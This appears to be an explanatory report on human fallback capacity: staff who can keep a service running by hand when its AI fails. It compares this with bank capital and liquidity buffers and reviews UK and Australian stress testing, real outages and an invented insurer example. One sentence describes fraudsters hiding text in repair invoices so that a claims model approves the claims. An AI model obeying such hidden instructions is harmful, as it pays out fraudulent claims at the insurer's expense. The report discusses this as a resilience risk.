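# Human fallback capacity as a buffer against AI failure

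## Capital buffers, stress tests and the case for a human equivalent

Human fallback capacity is the people, skills, tools and written procedures that let a service continue without its usual artificial intelligence (AI). An insurer has some if its staff can still assess claims when the AI that normally does so is off, and a bank has some if its staff can still check suspicious payments by hand. This capacity matters more as AI takes over more routine work. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two UK financial regulators, survey the industry every two years. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms that responded in 2026 used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators warned that differences between the surveys limit direct comparison.

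Any of those firms could lose its AI for a time. Software breaks, suppliers withdraw products, attackers get in, and a firm may have to switch off a system it no longer trusts. Banks have long faced a similar problem with money, and they deal with it partly by holding buffers. A buffer is a stock that an organisation holds above its day-to-day needs, so that it can draw on the stock in a shock and keep its service running. Bank regulators have worked out what counts as a buffer, how to measure it, how large it should be and how to test whether it would be enough. If trained people can act as a buffer against the loss of AI, some of those methods might carry over.

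A hypothetical insurer will serve as the running example. It handles 1,000 claims a day with AI, and every figure about it is invented.

### Capital and liquidity

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. Suppose a bank has lent out £90 million, keeps £10 million in cash and government bonds, and owes its depositors £92 million. The remaining £8 million, which belongs to the shareholders, is its capital. The table below, also with invented figures, compares a week in which borrowers fail to repay this bank £5 million with one in which depositors withdraw £5 million.

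| £ million | At the start | After loan losses of 5 | After withdrawals of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total assets | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 | 87 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The bad loans shrink the bank's assets to £95 million, but it still owes its depositors £92 million. The shareholders therefore bear the whole loss, and their £8 million becomes £3 million. This happens without anyone having to decide it or carry it out, and the bank can open the next morning and keep paying its depositors. A loss of £10 million would leave the bank insolvent, with £90 million of assets and £92 million of debts.

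A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay. Although people often talk about a bank "holding" capital, the money may well be out on loan rather than in a vault.

Withdrawals, unlike losses, do not reduce capital. When depositors take out £5 million, the bank's assets and debts fall by the same amount, so capital stays at £8 million. The bank meets withdrawals from its liquidity buffer, which is its stock of cash and of bonds it can quickly sell. A bank needs both a capital buffer and a liquidity buffer, because a shortage of cash can turn into a loss. If depositors wanted £15 million, this bank would pay out its £10 million of liquid assets and then have to sell loans in a hurry to raise the other £5 million. If buyers paid only 80 pence in the pound, it would have to sell £6.25 million of loans, and the £1.25 million loss would come out of capital.

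### How a stress test works

According to its *Stress testing* page, the Bank of England uses stress tests to check whether banks, insurers and other institutions could withstand a severe event such as a financial crisis. A test of bank capital has four steps.

A stress test begins with a scenario bad enough, and consistent enough, to show what would break. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario for the seven largest and most systemic UK lenders combined deep recessions in the UK and abroad with large falls in asset prices, higher global interest rates and heavy misconduct costs, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*. In the scenario, UK output shrank by 5% and house prices fell by 28%. The Bank did not intend this as a forecast.

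The next step is to work out what the scenario would cost each bank. The loss on a group of loans is the amount lent, times the share that defaults, times the share of the defaulted money that the bank never gets back. Say the small bank above has £60 million in mortgages and £30 million in business loans. In the scenario, 4% of the mortgages default and the bank, selling houses in a weak market, loses a quarter of that money, or £0.6 million. Businesses default on 15% of their loans, and the bank loses 60% of that money, or £2.7 million. The losses total £3.3 million, but the bank still earns £0.8 million over the same period, so its capital falls by £2.5 million.

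The regulator then compares the remaining buffer, here £5.5 million, with a floor. If the floor is £4 million, the bank passes. If the floor is £6 million, the bank is £0.5 million short and has to act. It can keep its profits instead of paying dividends, sell new shares or cut back its riskier lending. Real floors are usually percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky business loan counts for more than a government bond.

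All seven lenders passed the stress test in 2025, as Newsio's *Bank of England warns of heightened risks but trims banks reserve requirements* (2025) reported. Alongside the results, the Bank announced that it would cut its benchmark for the sector's capital from 14% to 13% in 2027. According to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, the Bank said this would still leave lenders £60 billion above their minimum requirements, so that they could go on lending in a crisis. The Bank can also raise one layer of the requirement, the countercyclical capital buffer, in good years and release it in bad ones. It kept this buffer at 2% in July 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted.

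### What human fallback capacity absorbs

Human fallback capacity turns a stoppage into a degraded service, meaning one that is slower, smaller or less accurate but still meets the most important needs. However, staff cannot absorb a loss as capital does. If the insurer's AI has spent a month overpaying claims, whatever the insurer fails to recover comes out of its capital.

Suppose the insurer's AI is down for five working days. With no fallback, 5,000 claims pile up and nobody gets an answer, including the family who need somewhere to sleep because their house has burned down. If staff can assess 300 claims a day by hand, they finish 1,500 in the week and leave a queue of 3,500. That is poor service by normal standards, but staff can take the urgent claims first. As long as they can identify those claims and there are no more than 300 of them a day, everyone with an urgent claim gets an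 answer.

The 300 claims a day are a buffer only if staff have the hours to process them. If the same people normally spend the day on complaints and difficult cases, the insurer has to decide whether that work can wait too. If it can't, the insurer has counted the same hours twice.

An AI dependence test is a stress test for this kind of buffer. It uses an exercise or calculation to find out what happens to a service, firm or sector that loses the AI it relies on. It can follow the same steps as the bank's test. The scenario is the failure of a named system for a stated time. Instead of projecting losses, the tester estimates the work the AI would have done, then subtracts the work people could take over. If the work left undone would push service below the lowest acceptable level, the firm has to hire, train, practise or rely less on the AI.

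### The properties that make capital a buffer

The analogy is useful only so far as people share the features that make capital work. Six of these matter most.

| Property | Bank capital | Human fallback capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has measured it | Yes, in the accounts | Needs evidence |
| It is there before the shock | Yes, as money from shareholders and past profits | Needs evidence |
| It covers any kind of loss | Yes | No |
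| It works without anyone acting | Yes | No |
| The firm may use it | Yes, above the regulatory minimum | Yes |
| The firm can rebuild it | Yes, from profits or new shares | Yes, but perhaps slowly |

A pound of capital covers a pound of loss from any source, whether bad mortgages, a fraud, a fine or a fire. Skill is much more specific. Someone who can value a damaged car can't necessarily value a factory's lost production, let alone screen for fraud or price policies. For some jobs no number of people would be enough, such as checking each card payment in the moment before it goes through.

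The choice of scenario therefore matters more when testing people than when testing capital. Capital that a bank builds up for one stress scenario still absorbs losses in a different crisis. But an insurer that trains its staff to work without the claims system may be largely unprepared if it loses fraud screening instead.

Human fallback also depends on somebody noticing the failure, deciding to switch over and calling in the staff, whereas capital absorbs a loss whether or not anyone has noticed it. A complete outage is easy to notice. A silent failure, in which the AI keeps answering but gets the answers wrong, is much harder to spot, and trained staff can sit idle while the damage grows. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes an industry source, Meghji, who thinks that most institutions using AI have not defined what abnormal behaviour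 would look like, and so would switch a model off too late. Meghji adds that in payments or fraud screening, "yanking it offline without a fallback is its own operational incident." This is one person's judgement rather than a measurement, but it points to a real weakness of the human buffer.

Human fallback capacity compares fairly well with bank capital in how easily it can be used and rebuilt. An insurer can normally put its own staff on manual claims without asking permission, while a bank has to stay above its minimum capital requirement even in a crisis. Losses destroy capital, whereas using staff this way may even strengthen the reserve, because a week of manual claims tires them but also gives them practice. A firm can also rebuild the reserve by training people, but how long that takes is less certain, and a firm whose last experienced assessors have retired may have nobody left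 to teach the new ones.

The remaining questions are whether a firm knows how much human capacity it has and whether that capacity is still there. Neither can be determined from a staff list. The right measure is unaided performance, or how fast and accurately people do a task with the AI switched off, and the dependable way to measure it is to test them without the AI. Deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, can eliminate this capacity even if nobody resigns. Capital can also erode unnoticed when a bank is slow to admit that its loans have gone bad. Auditors and supervisors routinely look for bad loans, but there are no comparable accounts for lost skill.

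### Closer to liquidity than to capital

Human fallback capacity is more like a bank's liquidity buffer than its capital buffer. It keeps a service going when something the firm normally relies on is unavailable, but it does not cover losses. Either reserve works only if someone acts, as when a bank's treasurer sells bonds or the insurer's managers move staff onto claims. Both cost money even when unused, since cash earns less than loans and training takes paid hours. Both may also run short when many firms need them in the same week.

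Above all, both provide time to respond. International rules require large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover the net cash outflow expected over 30 days of stress. The insurer could likewise describe its human reserve as the number of days staff could keep up with urgent claims before they became exhausted or the backlog grew unmanageable. If the supplier has withdrawn the AI for good, the insurer has those days to find a replacement.

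Human fallback capacity is only partly like a bank's cash reserve. Cash can pay any depositor, while skills fit particular tasks and can fade without practice. A bank with enough cash can also meet an enormous run in one afternoon, though it then has no cash left. The insurer's staff come back every morning, but they can't do much more than 300 claims a day, so Tuesday's capacity doesn't help them process 1,000 claims on Monday. A test of human capacity therefore needs to measure both how much work people can do per day and how many days they can keep it up, whereas a bank's treasurer mostly worries about the total amount of cash.

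### Official AI stress testing in the UK

UK authorities spent much of 2026 working out how to test the financial system against trouble from AI. In January, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, publicly called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said of a major AI incident, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). By then, about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI in core work, including processing insurance claims.

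Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, agreed that stress testing was a valuable tool, and described three pieces of work. The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might all buy or sell together and make a market fall worse. These are reasonable answers to the committee, which had asked about market shocks, but none measures how much work people could do if a firm's own AI stopped.

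The committee had also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which brings them under the financial regulators' oversight. The Treasury has since designated four companies, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. This oversight may make a supplier's failure less likely, but it does not itself enable customers to work through one, and regulated firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

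The official exercise closest to an AI dependence test is the Bank of England's cyber stress test, which deals with interrupted services rather than lost money. The Bank's page *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the exercise as exploratory, and important firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. The 2026 round, which began in April, uses a scenario of disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027. An outage at a cloud provider would take down AI that runs there, so firms may well have to think about working without it. But the Bank's description contains no measure of what staff could do by hand.

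In an earlier round, on corrupted data in a retail payments system, the Bank distinguished contingencies, such as another way of delivering a payment, from mitigation, such as giving credit to the people whose payments are stuck. Manual claims handling is a contingency. The insurer could also mitigate, by sending every claimant with a damaged home a standard advance and examining the claim later. That would cost it some money in mistaken payments, but it would need fewer trained people on the day, so capital and liquidity can partly substitute for staff.

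In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario. Such an exercise examines how banks, investors and other firms affect one another under stress, instead of testing each alone. One of the report's unnamed sources said that nothing had been decided. The report listed worries about herding by trading agents, weak cyber defences and a fall in the value of AI companies. AI is the source of the shock in all of these, and none involves a firm that has lost its AI and has to manage without it.

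Later that month the Bank of England and the FCA published their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT and Wraight report results on how widely firms use AI, how much autonomy they give it, who supplies it and what worries them about it. Neither account includes a figure for how much work staff could do if the AI systems were switched off.

Some of the survey results are still relevant. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't show how well people could carry on without AI, because approving a recommendation is a different task from producing one. A person who approves 200 a day might produce 20 alone, or 100. The figures on suppliers are more worrying. Third parties provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only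 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for those built in-house. A firm that does not understand a system probably cannot repair it when it breaks, and must either wait for the supplier or do the work some other way.

The most definite step came in November. In the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and linking firms through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a scenario on frontier AI (the most capable models) in the 2027 round of CORST. The test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption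 and restore services. The Bank has also planned a December exercise in which the authorities will practise coordinating their response to several incidents at once.

Business Quarter describes the 2027 test as mainly about sophisticated cyber attacks and mentions no measure of human fallback. But a bank under attack might have to shut down its own AI for fear that an intruder had tampered with it, and how much of its service continued over the next few days would then depend partly on what its staff could do by hand. The Bank would learn how much service staff could maintain only if it asked firms to report that figure and show how they had arrived at it.

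## Choosing the AI failure and the level of service to be kept

The first step in an AI dependence test is to choose which failure to plan for and how much of the service must continue during it. These choices largely determine the result. Staff who could keep an insurer running through a morning's outage might have an unmanageable backlog after a month, and a firm that has promised to answer only emergencies needs far fewer trained people than one that has promised to answer everybody.

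It makes sense to settle the level of service first, because customers need much the same things whatever has gone wrong with the AI. Australian insurers already have to do this under rules from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), in force since July, requires an insurer to treat claims processing as a critical operation unless it can justify not doing so. The insurer must then set the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it would accept losing, and the minimum service it would maintain under alternative arrangements. Its board approves these limits, and the insurer must tell APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds them.

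The hypothetical insurer needs its own limits, which are again invented. Of the 1,000 claims it receives each day, 250 are urgent, for instance because a family has nowhere to sleep or a traveller needs treatment abroad. The insurer must decide those the same day. The other 750 can wait up to 20 working days.

Staff who can assess 300 claims a day by hand would meet the first limit and have time for 50 routine claims. The queue would still grow by 700 claims a day, so after four weeks 14,000 would be waiting and the oldest would be about to pass the 20-day limit. These staff could therefore cover a week without AI but not its permanent loss.

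### Finding out what depends on the AI

APRA's guidance next has firms look at the resources and suppliers behind each critical operation. This can be difficult with AI. After reviewing large banks, insurers and pension trustees, APRA (2026) observed in an April letter to industry that suppliers increasingly build AI into other software, so firms can't always see which models they rely on. Some firms also depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI.

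The uses APRA lists include claims triage, or sorting claims by urgency. If the insurer's AI does the sorting as well as the assessing, an outage leaves staff with 1,000 unsorted claims, and they have to find the 250 urgent ones before they can decide them. At a minute per claim, the sorting takes almost 17 hours of work a day. Asking on the claim form whether the claimant has somewhere safe to stay would remove much of the problem, but only if somebody has noticed beforehand that the sorting depends on the AI.

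Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposes a method for this kind of planning in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026). Shelby argues that firms check whether their AI is accurate, fair and well governed, but often don't ask whether the service would survive without it. The method starts with a register of every AI component behind each important service, including those inside purchased products. The firm then ranks each component by criticality (how badly its loss would damage the service) and substitutability (how easily the service could continue without it). The ranking produces four tiers, shown here with invented examples from the insurer.

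| Tier | Criticality | If the AI is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Screening every claim for fraud |
| 2 | High | Another model, fixed rules or people can take over | Assessing claims |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Forecasting claims from weather data |
| 4 | Low | Easy to replace | Drafting routine letters |

Firms should try to move tools out of the first tier and rehearse the fallback for those in the second. But the second tier is too broad for a test of human capacity, because it includes both tools that another model could replace and tools that only people could replace. Firms need trained staff mainly for the latter.

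Shelby's most useful claim is that a written fallback plan protects nobody unless the firm can carry it out. Human oversight counts only if the firm has staff for it who can still do the work without AI and who practise doing so. If a firm has let its manual process lapse, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the tool as having none. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant that answers customers' questions falls in the second tier if a contact centre can take over the volume. But as long as the assistant works well, managers will be tempted to shrink the contact centre, and each cut moves the assistant closer to the first tier even though the software hasn't changed.

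The argument is based on regulation and stylised cases, so it doesn't establish how common fictional fallbacks are. APRA's letter offers some evidence, since few of the firms it reviewed had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. These were large firms in one country, and APRA didn't report how well their staff could work by hand.

### Five ways to lose an AI system

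The failures below differ in who notices them and how much warning they give, and therefore in what they ask of staff.

| Failure | Who notices first | Warning | What else may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | Staff and customers, almost at once | None | Other tools that use the same provider |
| Long outage | Staff and customers, almost at once | None, and nobody may know at first that it will be long | The same tools, and perhaps a backup that other customers have overloaded |
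| Silent failure | Often customers, after days or weeks | None | Nothing stops, but other tools using the model may also be wrong |
| Withdrawal by the provider | The provider, which tells its customers | Perhaps months if planned, none if sudden | Every tool built on that model |
| Deliberate switch-off | The firm's managers or its regulator | Some if doubts grow slowly, almost none in an attack | Every tool the firm no longer trusts, possibly including the backup |

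**Short outages** mostly require deciding whether to wait. In one incident that OpenAI describes, a configuration change sent too much traffic to too few machines, and some people couldn't use ChatGPT on the web for about 40 minutes. An insurer that moved its staff onto manual claims would hardly have got them started before the AI came back. But nobody knows in advance how long an outage will last. Suppose all 250 urgent claims are waiting at 9 a.m. and staff can assess 300 in an eight-hour day. They need six hours and 40 minutes, so they have to start by 10.20 to finish by 5 p.m. The insurer can therefore wait at most 80 minutes for the AI to recover.

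**Long outages** last a whole working day or several. A copy of Anthropic's incident record, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), shows that a network problem in March raised error rates on two Claude models for almost ten hours. Many requests may still have succeeded, but a firm that needs same-day decisions could have missed its deadline. If an outage lasts for days, the insurer also needs a rota, people to cover the staff's normal duties, and a plan for the queue.

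Silent failures are harder on people because they have to notice the failure as well as cover for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, got worse in the spring of 2026 but kept answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes, all resolved by 20 April, and says that customers who connected their own software directly to the models were unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the reported symptoms varied widely. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed they were causing the problem themselves.

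Even a model's developer may have to learn of such a failure from its customers. Anthropic said after an earlier episode that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Programmers have a reason to complain when their code doesn't work, but a claimant whom the insurer has overpaid may never mention it.

Suppose the insurer's AI makes bad decisions for six weeks before anyone notices. Staff then have to handle new claims by hand, and 30,000 old decisions need review. If staff can review only 50 old decisions a day after handling urgent claims, reviewing them all would take 600 working days. The insurer would have to check a sample, start with the largest payments, or wait for an AI it trusts to do the review.

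Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits in advance on wrong answers as well as on downtime. The insurer might accept two wrong decisions in every 100 and treat the AI as failed at five (both figures are invented). Without such a limit, managers would have to argue about whether the AI had failed while it kept deciding claims.

**Withdrawal by a provider** can be the easiest failure to manage or one of the hardest, depending on the notice given. With several months' notice, the insurer can test a replacement and train extra staff in case it is late. If a legal dispute or bankruptcy ends access overnight, people have to do the work until a replacement is ready, and nobody is working to restore the old system. *APRA's AI letter*, by the law firm MinterEllison, advises that a credible exit strategy needs a documented fallback in case an AI system fails, is withdrawn or gives unacceptable outputs.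 It also warns of providers that update a model without telling customers. Such an update in effect withdraws, without notice, the version a firm has tested.

In **a deliberate switch-off**, unlike the other failures, the AI still runs but the firm chooses to do without it. Managers might do this because they suspect an intruder or find a pattern of bad decisions they can't explain. A firm with no fallback may well leave a doubtful system running, because stopping it would cause certain and immediate trouble. Having staff trained to take over makes it easier to switch the system off in time.

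The firm also has to work out how to tell when the restored AI is fit to use again. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) identifies this as a new problem for recovery planning. The experienced assessors are probably the best people to judge the insurer's AI, but by then they are busy with urgent claims. A plan for a switch-off should include the hours they need for both tasks.

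### The outage of 3 September 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed for some users on the same Thursday morning. Single outages were common, but Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported a similar case in June 2024, when failures of ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity overlapped.

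Anthropic reported errors at 6.23 a.m. Pacific time (ITPro, *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). Its engineers had identified the cause by 6.41 but did not roll out a fix until 9.06, according to status entries collected in Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). Grok was down for about three and a half hours from 6.30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI began at 7.43 and was fixed at 8.17, but that another period of errors followed.

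The failures spread to products built on these models. 9to5Google reported that the AI coding agent Cursor had confirmed an outage caused by Grok and Claude being down. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a service notice for staff and students, warned that other applications relying on OpenAI's models might also fail, with no estimate of when they would recover.

No one has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that it agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of that centre, where SpaceXAI owns the chips. Anthropic cited only an infrastructure issue. Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI attributed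 its failure to the routing error. The large cloud providers reported no downtime.

A customer that bought Claude and Grok as backups for each other might therefore have lost both to a single failure. But the timings also show that a backup could have helped. A firm able to switch from Claude to OpenAI's models could have used them for about 80 minutes before the routing error began, and again for at least part of the time after 8.17. Google's Gemini had no officially confirmed outage, although Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* cites outside monitoring that found a shorter period of failures in the service that other software uses to access Gemini.

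### Cheaper substitutes for people

For many of these failures, a second AI provider is a better fallback than trained people. It could take over all 1,000 of the insurer's claims within minutes, while staff could manage 300 and would tire after a week. It might also cost little until the insurer used it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended using several models after the September outage, alongside fallback workflows and continuity plans. Shelby likewise suggests placing a software layer between a firm's applications and the model, so the firm can change providers without rebuilding everything. The insurer would have to test the second model on its own claims and repeat the test whenever either model changed, but this is probably still cheaper than keeping dozens of people in practice.

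The insurer could also use a rule-based system, such as a short program that pays for three nights in a hotel whenever a customer with a valid policy reports a house fire. Such a program can run on the insurer's own computers, gives the same answer every time, and needs no AI. Shelby gives the example of a bank that has replaced its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps the old rules up to date, it can return to them if the model fails.

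Pausing work is even cheaper, and the insurer has already decided that 750 claims a day can wait, so it needs no fallback for them in a short outage. If simple rules could settle 100 of the 250 urgent claims, people would need to decide only 150 a day. A firm would therefore waste money by training enough staff to replace its AI completely.

These alternatives deserve to come first in most plans for an ordinary outage. They work less well in three situations.

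A second provider may fail for the same reason as the first, as the Memphis connection suggests. The insurer can reduce this risk by asking both providers where their models run, but they may not say, and the answer can change after the insurer signs the contract. A model on the insurer's own machines would avoid shared data centres, but it would cost more and could still fail along with the insurer's network.

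The insurer may also stop trusting AI in general. If fraudsters discover that hidden text in a repair invoice makes the insurer's model approve the claim, another company's model might approve the same invoice. Until someone has shown that it doesn't, switching providers could continue the losses. The insurer could still use fixed rules, but these handle only the cases that the people who wrote them foresaw. A rule that checks whether a policy is valid and a sum is below a limit can't easily judge whether a family's account of a partly flooded house makes sense, and fraudsters who learn the limit can claim just below it.

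Finally, some work can't wait. Pausing urgent claims would break the insurer's own limit on the first day. If it paused fraud checks, the insurer would have to either pay claims unchecked or not pay them at all. In Australia, an insurer must maintain its minimum service through severe but plausible disruptions, so it can't plan to close until the AI works again.

People are most valuable when the work is urgent, the cases are too varied for fixed rules, and no available AI is trustworthy. A general switch-off therefore tests the human reserve better than an outage at a single provider. In the insurer's scenario, managers turn off every AI tool used in claims at 9 a.m. on a Monday, without warning, and leave them off for ten working days. The insurer has no rule-based system, and its claim form identifies the urgent cases. Routine claims can wait, but people have to decide 250 urgent ones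 each day.

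## How much work people can take over by hand

Several organisations have had to replace a machine with people at short notice, as the insurer does in its scenario, and their experience gives some idea of how much work people can take over. In each case below, ordinary software or a network stopped working, sometimes because of an attack, and none was an AI failure. The cases show how the volume and speed of work change after a sudden switch to people, but not how accurately people do a task they have left to AI for years.

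### When staff handle only the exceptions

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for UK aviation, the software that prepares flight plans for air traffic controllers shut down at 8.32 a.m. A flight plan is an airline's message giving an aircraft's type, speed and route. The software had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris in which two places, one in North Dakota and one in France, had the same three-letter code. It could not find a credible route through UK airspace, so it stopped rather than send controllers wrong data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also stopped, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

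From then on, staff had to type in flight data by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software typically handled 800 plans an hour in a busy period, while people could manage about 60, or 7.5% as many. Both equipment and training limited what they could do. NATS, the company that runs the service, had seven terminals for entering plans at its control centre in Swanwick, in southern England. Its Scottish centre also had terminals, but NATS had trained the staff there to make only minor corrections. If all seven Swanwick terminals were in use, 60 plans an hour is about one every seven minutes per terminal.

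Staff normally used these terminals to correct the few plans that the software rejected. NATS had bought only enough terminals and trained only enough people for that task, and had never meant the terminals to replace the software. A firm that gives its staff only the cases its AI can't handle may end up in the same position, with staff who may be very good at their work but are too few to handle more than the exceptions.

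Even so, UK airspace stayed open, and about 75% of the day's planned flights operated, according to NATS. One reason is that the controllers' system always stores the next four hours of flight data, so staff didn't have to start from nothing. But the stored data went out of date as aircraft changed speed or route. NATS therefore limited departures from European airports in steps, to match the amount of data its staff could enter.

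| Time | Event | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8.32 a.m. | Automatic processing stops | No limit |
| 11.00 a.m. | First limit, at about 75% of expected demand | 360 |
| 12.30 p.m. | Second limit, as the stored data runs out | 60 |
| 1.00 p.m. | Third limit | 30 |
| 2.27 p.m. | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 3.24 p.m. | NATS starts to ease the limits | Rising |
| 6.03 p.m. | NATS lifts the last limit | No limit |

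The insurer could build up a similar stock. If its AI wrote a short summary of each policy when a customer bought it, staff could use them in an outage instead of reading the full documents. The summaries would also go out of date, though more slowly than flight data.

NATS told the review that it would need about 200 extra staff to reach 80% of the software's capacity by hand. They would provide round-the-clock cover for the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually. NATS also said that manual entry on this scale would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The company had an obvious interest in not paying for the extra staff, but the independent panel agreed that a full manual substitute wasn't justified. It asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving.

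### People without their tools

Trained people can take over by hand only if they have the information and equipment they need. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, criminals lock its computers until it pays, and doctors and nurses may lose access to patient records, scans and the equipment that delivers drugs.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 cyberattacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It uses records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, and compares each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of care, and took two to three weeks to recover. Revenue from imaging fell by 44%, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance.

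The number of clinicians providing care did not change noticeably, so the loss of information and equipment probably caused the fall. The figures are only a rough guide to manual capacity, because some attacks caused little disruption, which lowers the average fall, and some hospitals may have turned patients away as a precaution. In one of the worst cases, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 to ask for help with the number of patients.

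Patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were more likely to die there. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) put the increase at 34–38% in the final study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper's main estimate was 21%, or about eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and was only marginally significant. A second comparison gave 36%, and the estimate for the most severe attacks was 36–55%. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. But a hospital that still treats four fifths of its usual patients may appear to be coping while some of them are seriously harmed.

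The US aviation outage of 13 November 2026 was a more extreme case of people losing their tools. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, halted all departures for more than four hours (Roda, *When nobody checks the work*). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a router that a contractor was replacing, which had flooded other routers with data. Five days later, investigators still hadn't determined the root cause (Funk, 2026, *DOT Secretary Sean Duffy keeps blaming L3Harris after FAA ground stop*). The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days before the outage, but officials did not link the two.

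The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones. Its controllers were as skilled as they had been the day before, but at first they could not handle any departures by hand. ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) reported that by early evening airlines had cancelled more than 1,000 flights and the FAA was about to let some aircraft leave. Airlines were still trying to catch up the next day, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

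Office workers were luckier when Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November, because they had other ways to reach each other. Email was down for almost 24 hours (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). Some Japanese workers went back to fax machines (Udinmwen, *Microsoft 365 outage forces Japanese workers back to fax machines*, 2026), and other firms relied on the telephone (Kerner, *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack*, 2026). These reports show that people could keep in touch, but not how much of their normal work they got done.

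*Microsoft 365 services remain offline in global outage* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed along with the company's email service. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused the outage. Copilot's users could have done the work themselves, waited, or opened another company's chatbot. Only the first is a human fallback, so a firm that wants to know its manual capacity has to find out which of these its staff would do.

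The insurer may be better off than an attacked hospital, because its phones, customer records and payment system can keep working when the AI is switched off. But staff who normally ask the AI to find a policy may not know where the documents are or have permission to open them. The insurer can check this on an ordinary afternoon by asking a few assessors to settle a claim from start to finish without AI.

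### When the machinery keeps running

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro stayed much closer to normal output after a cyber attack hit the whole company on 19 March 2019. According to Hydro, four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, using manual procedures and other labour-intensive workarounds.

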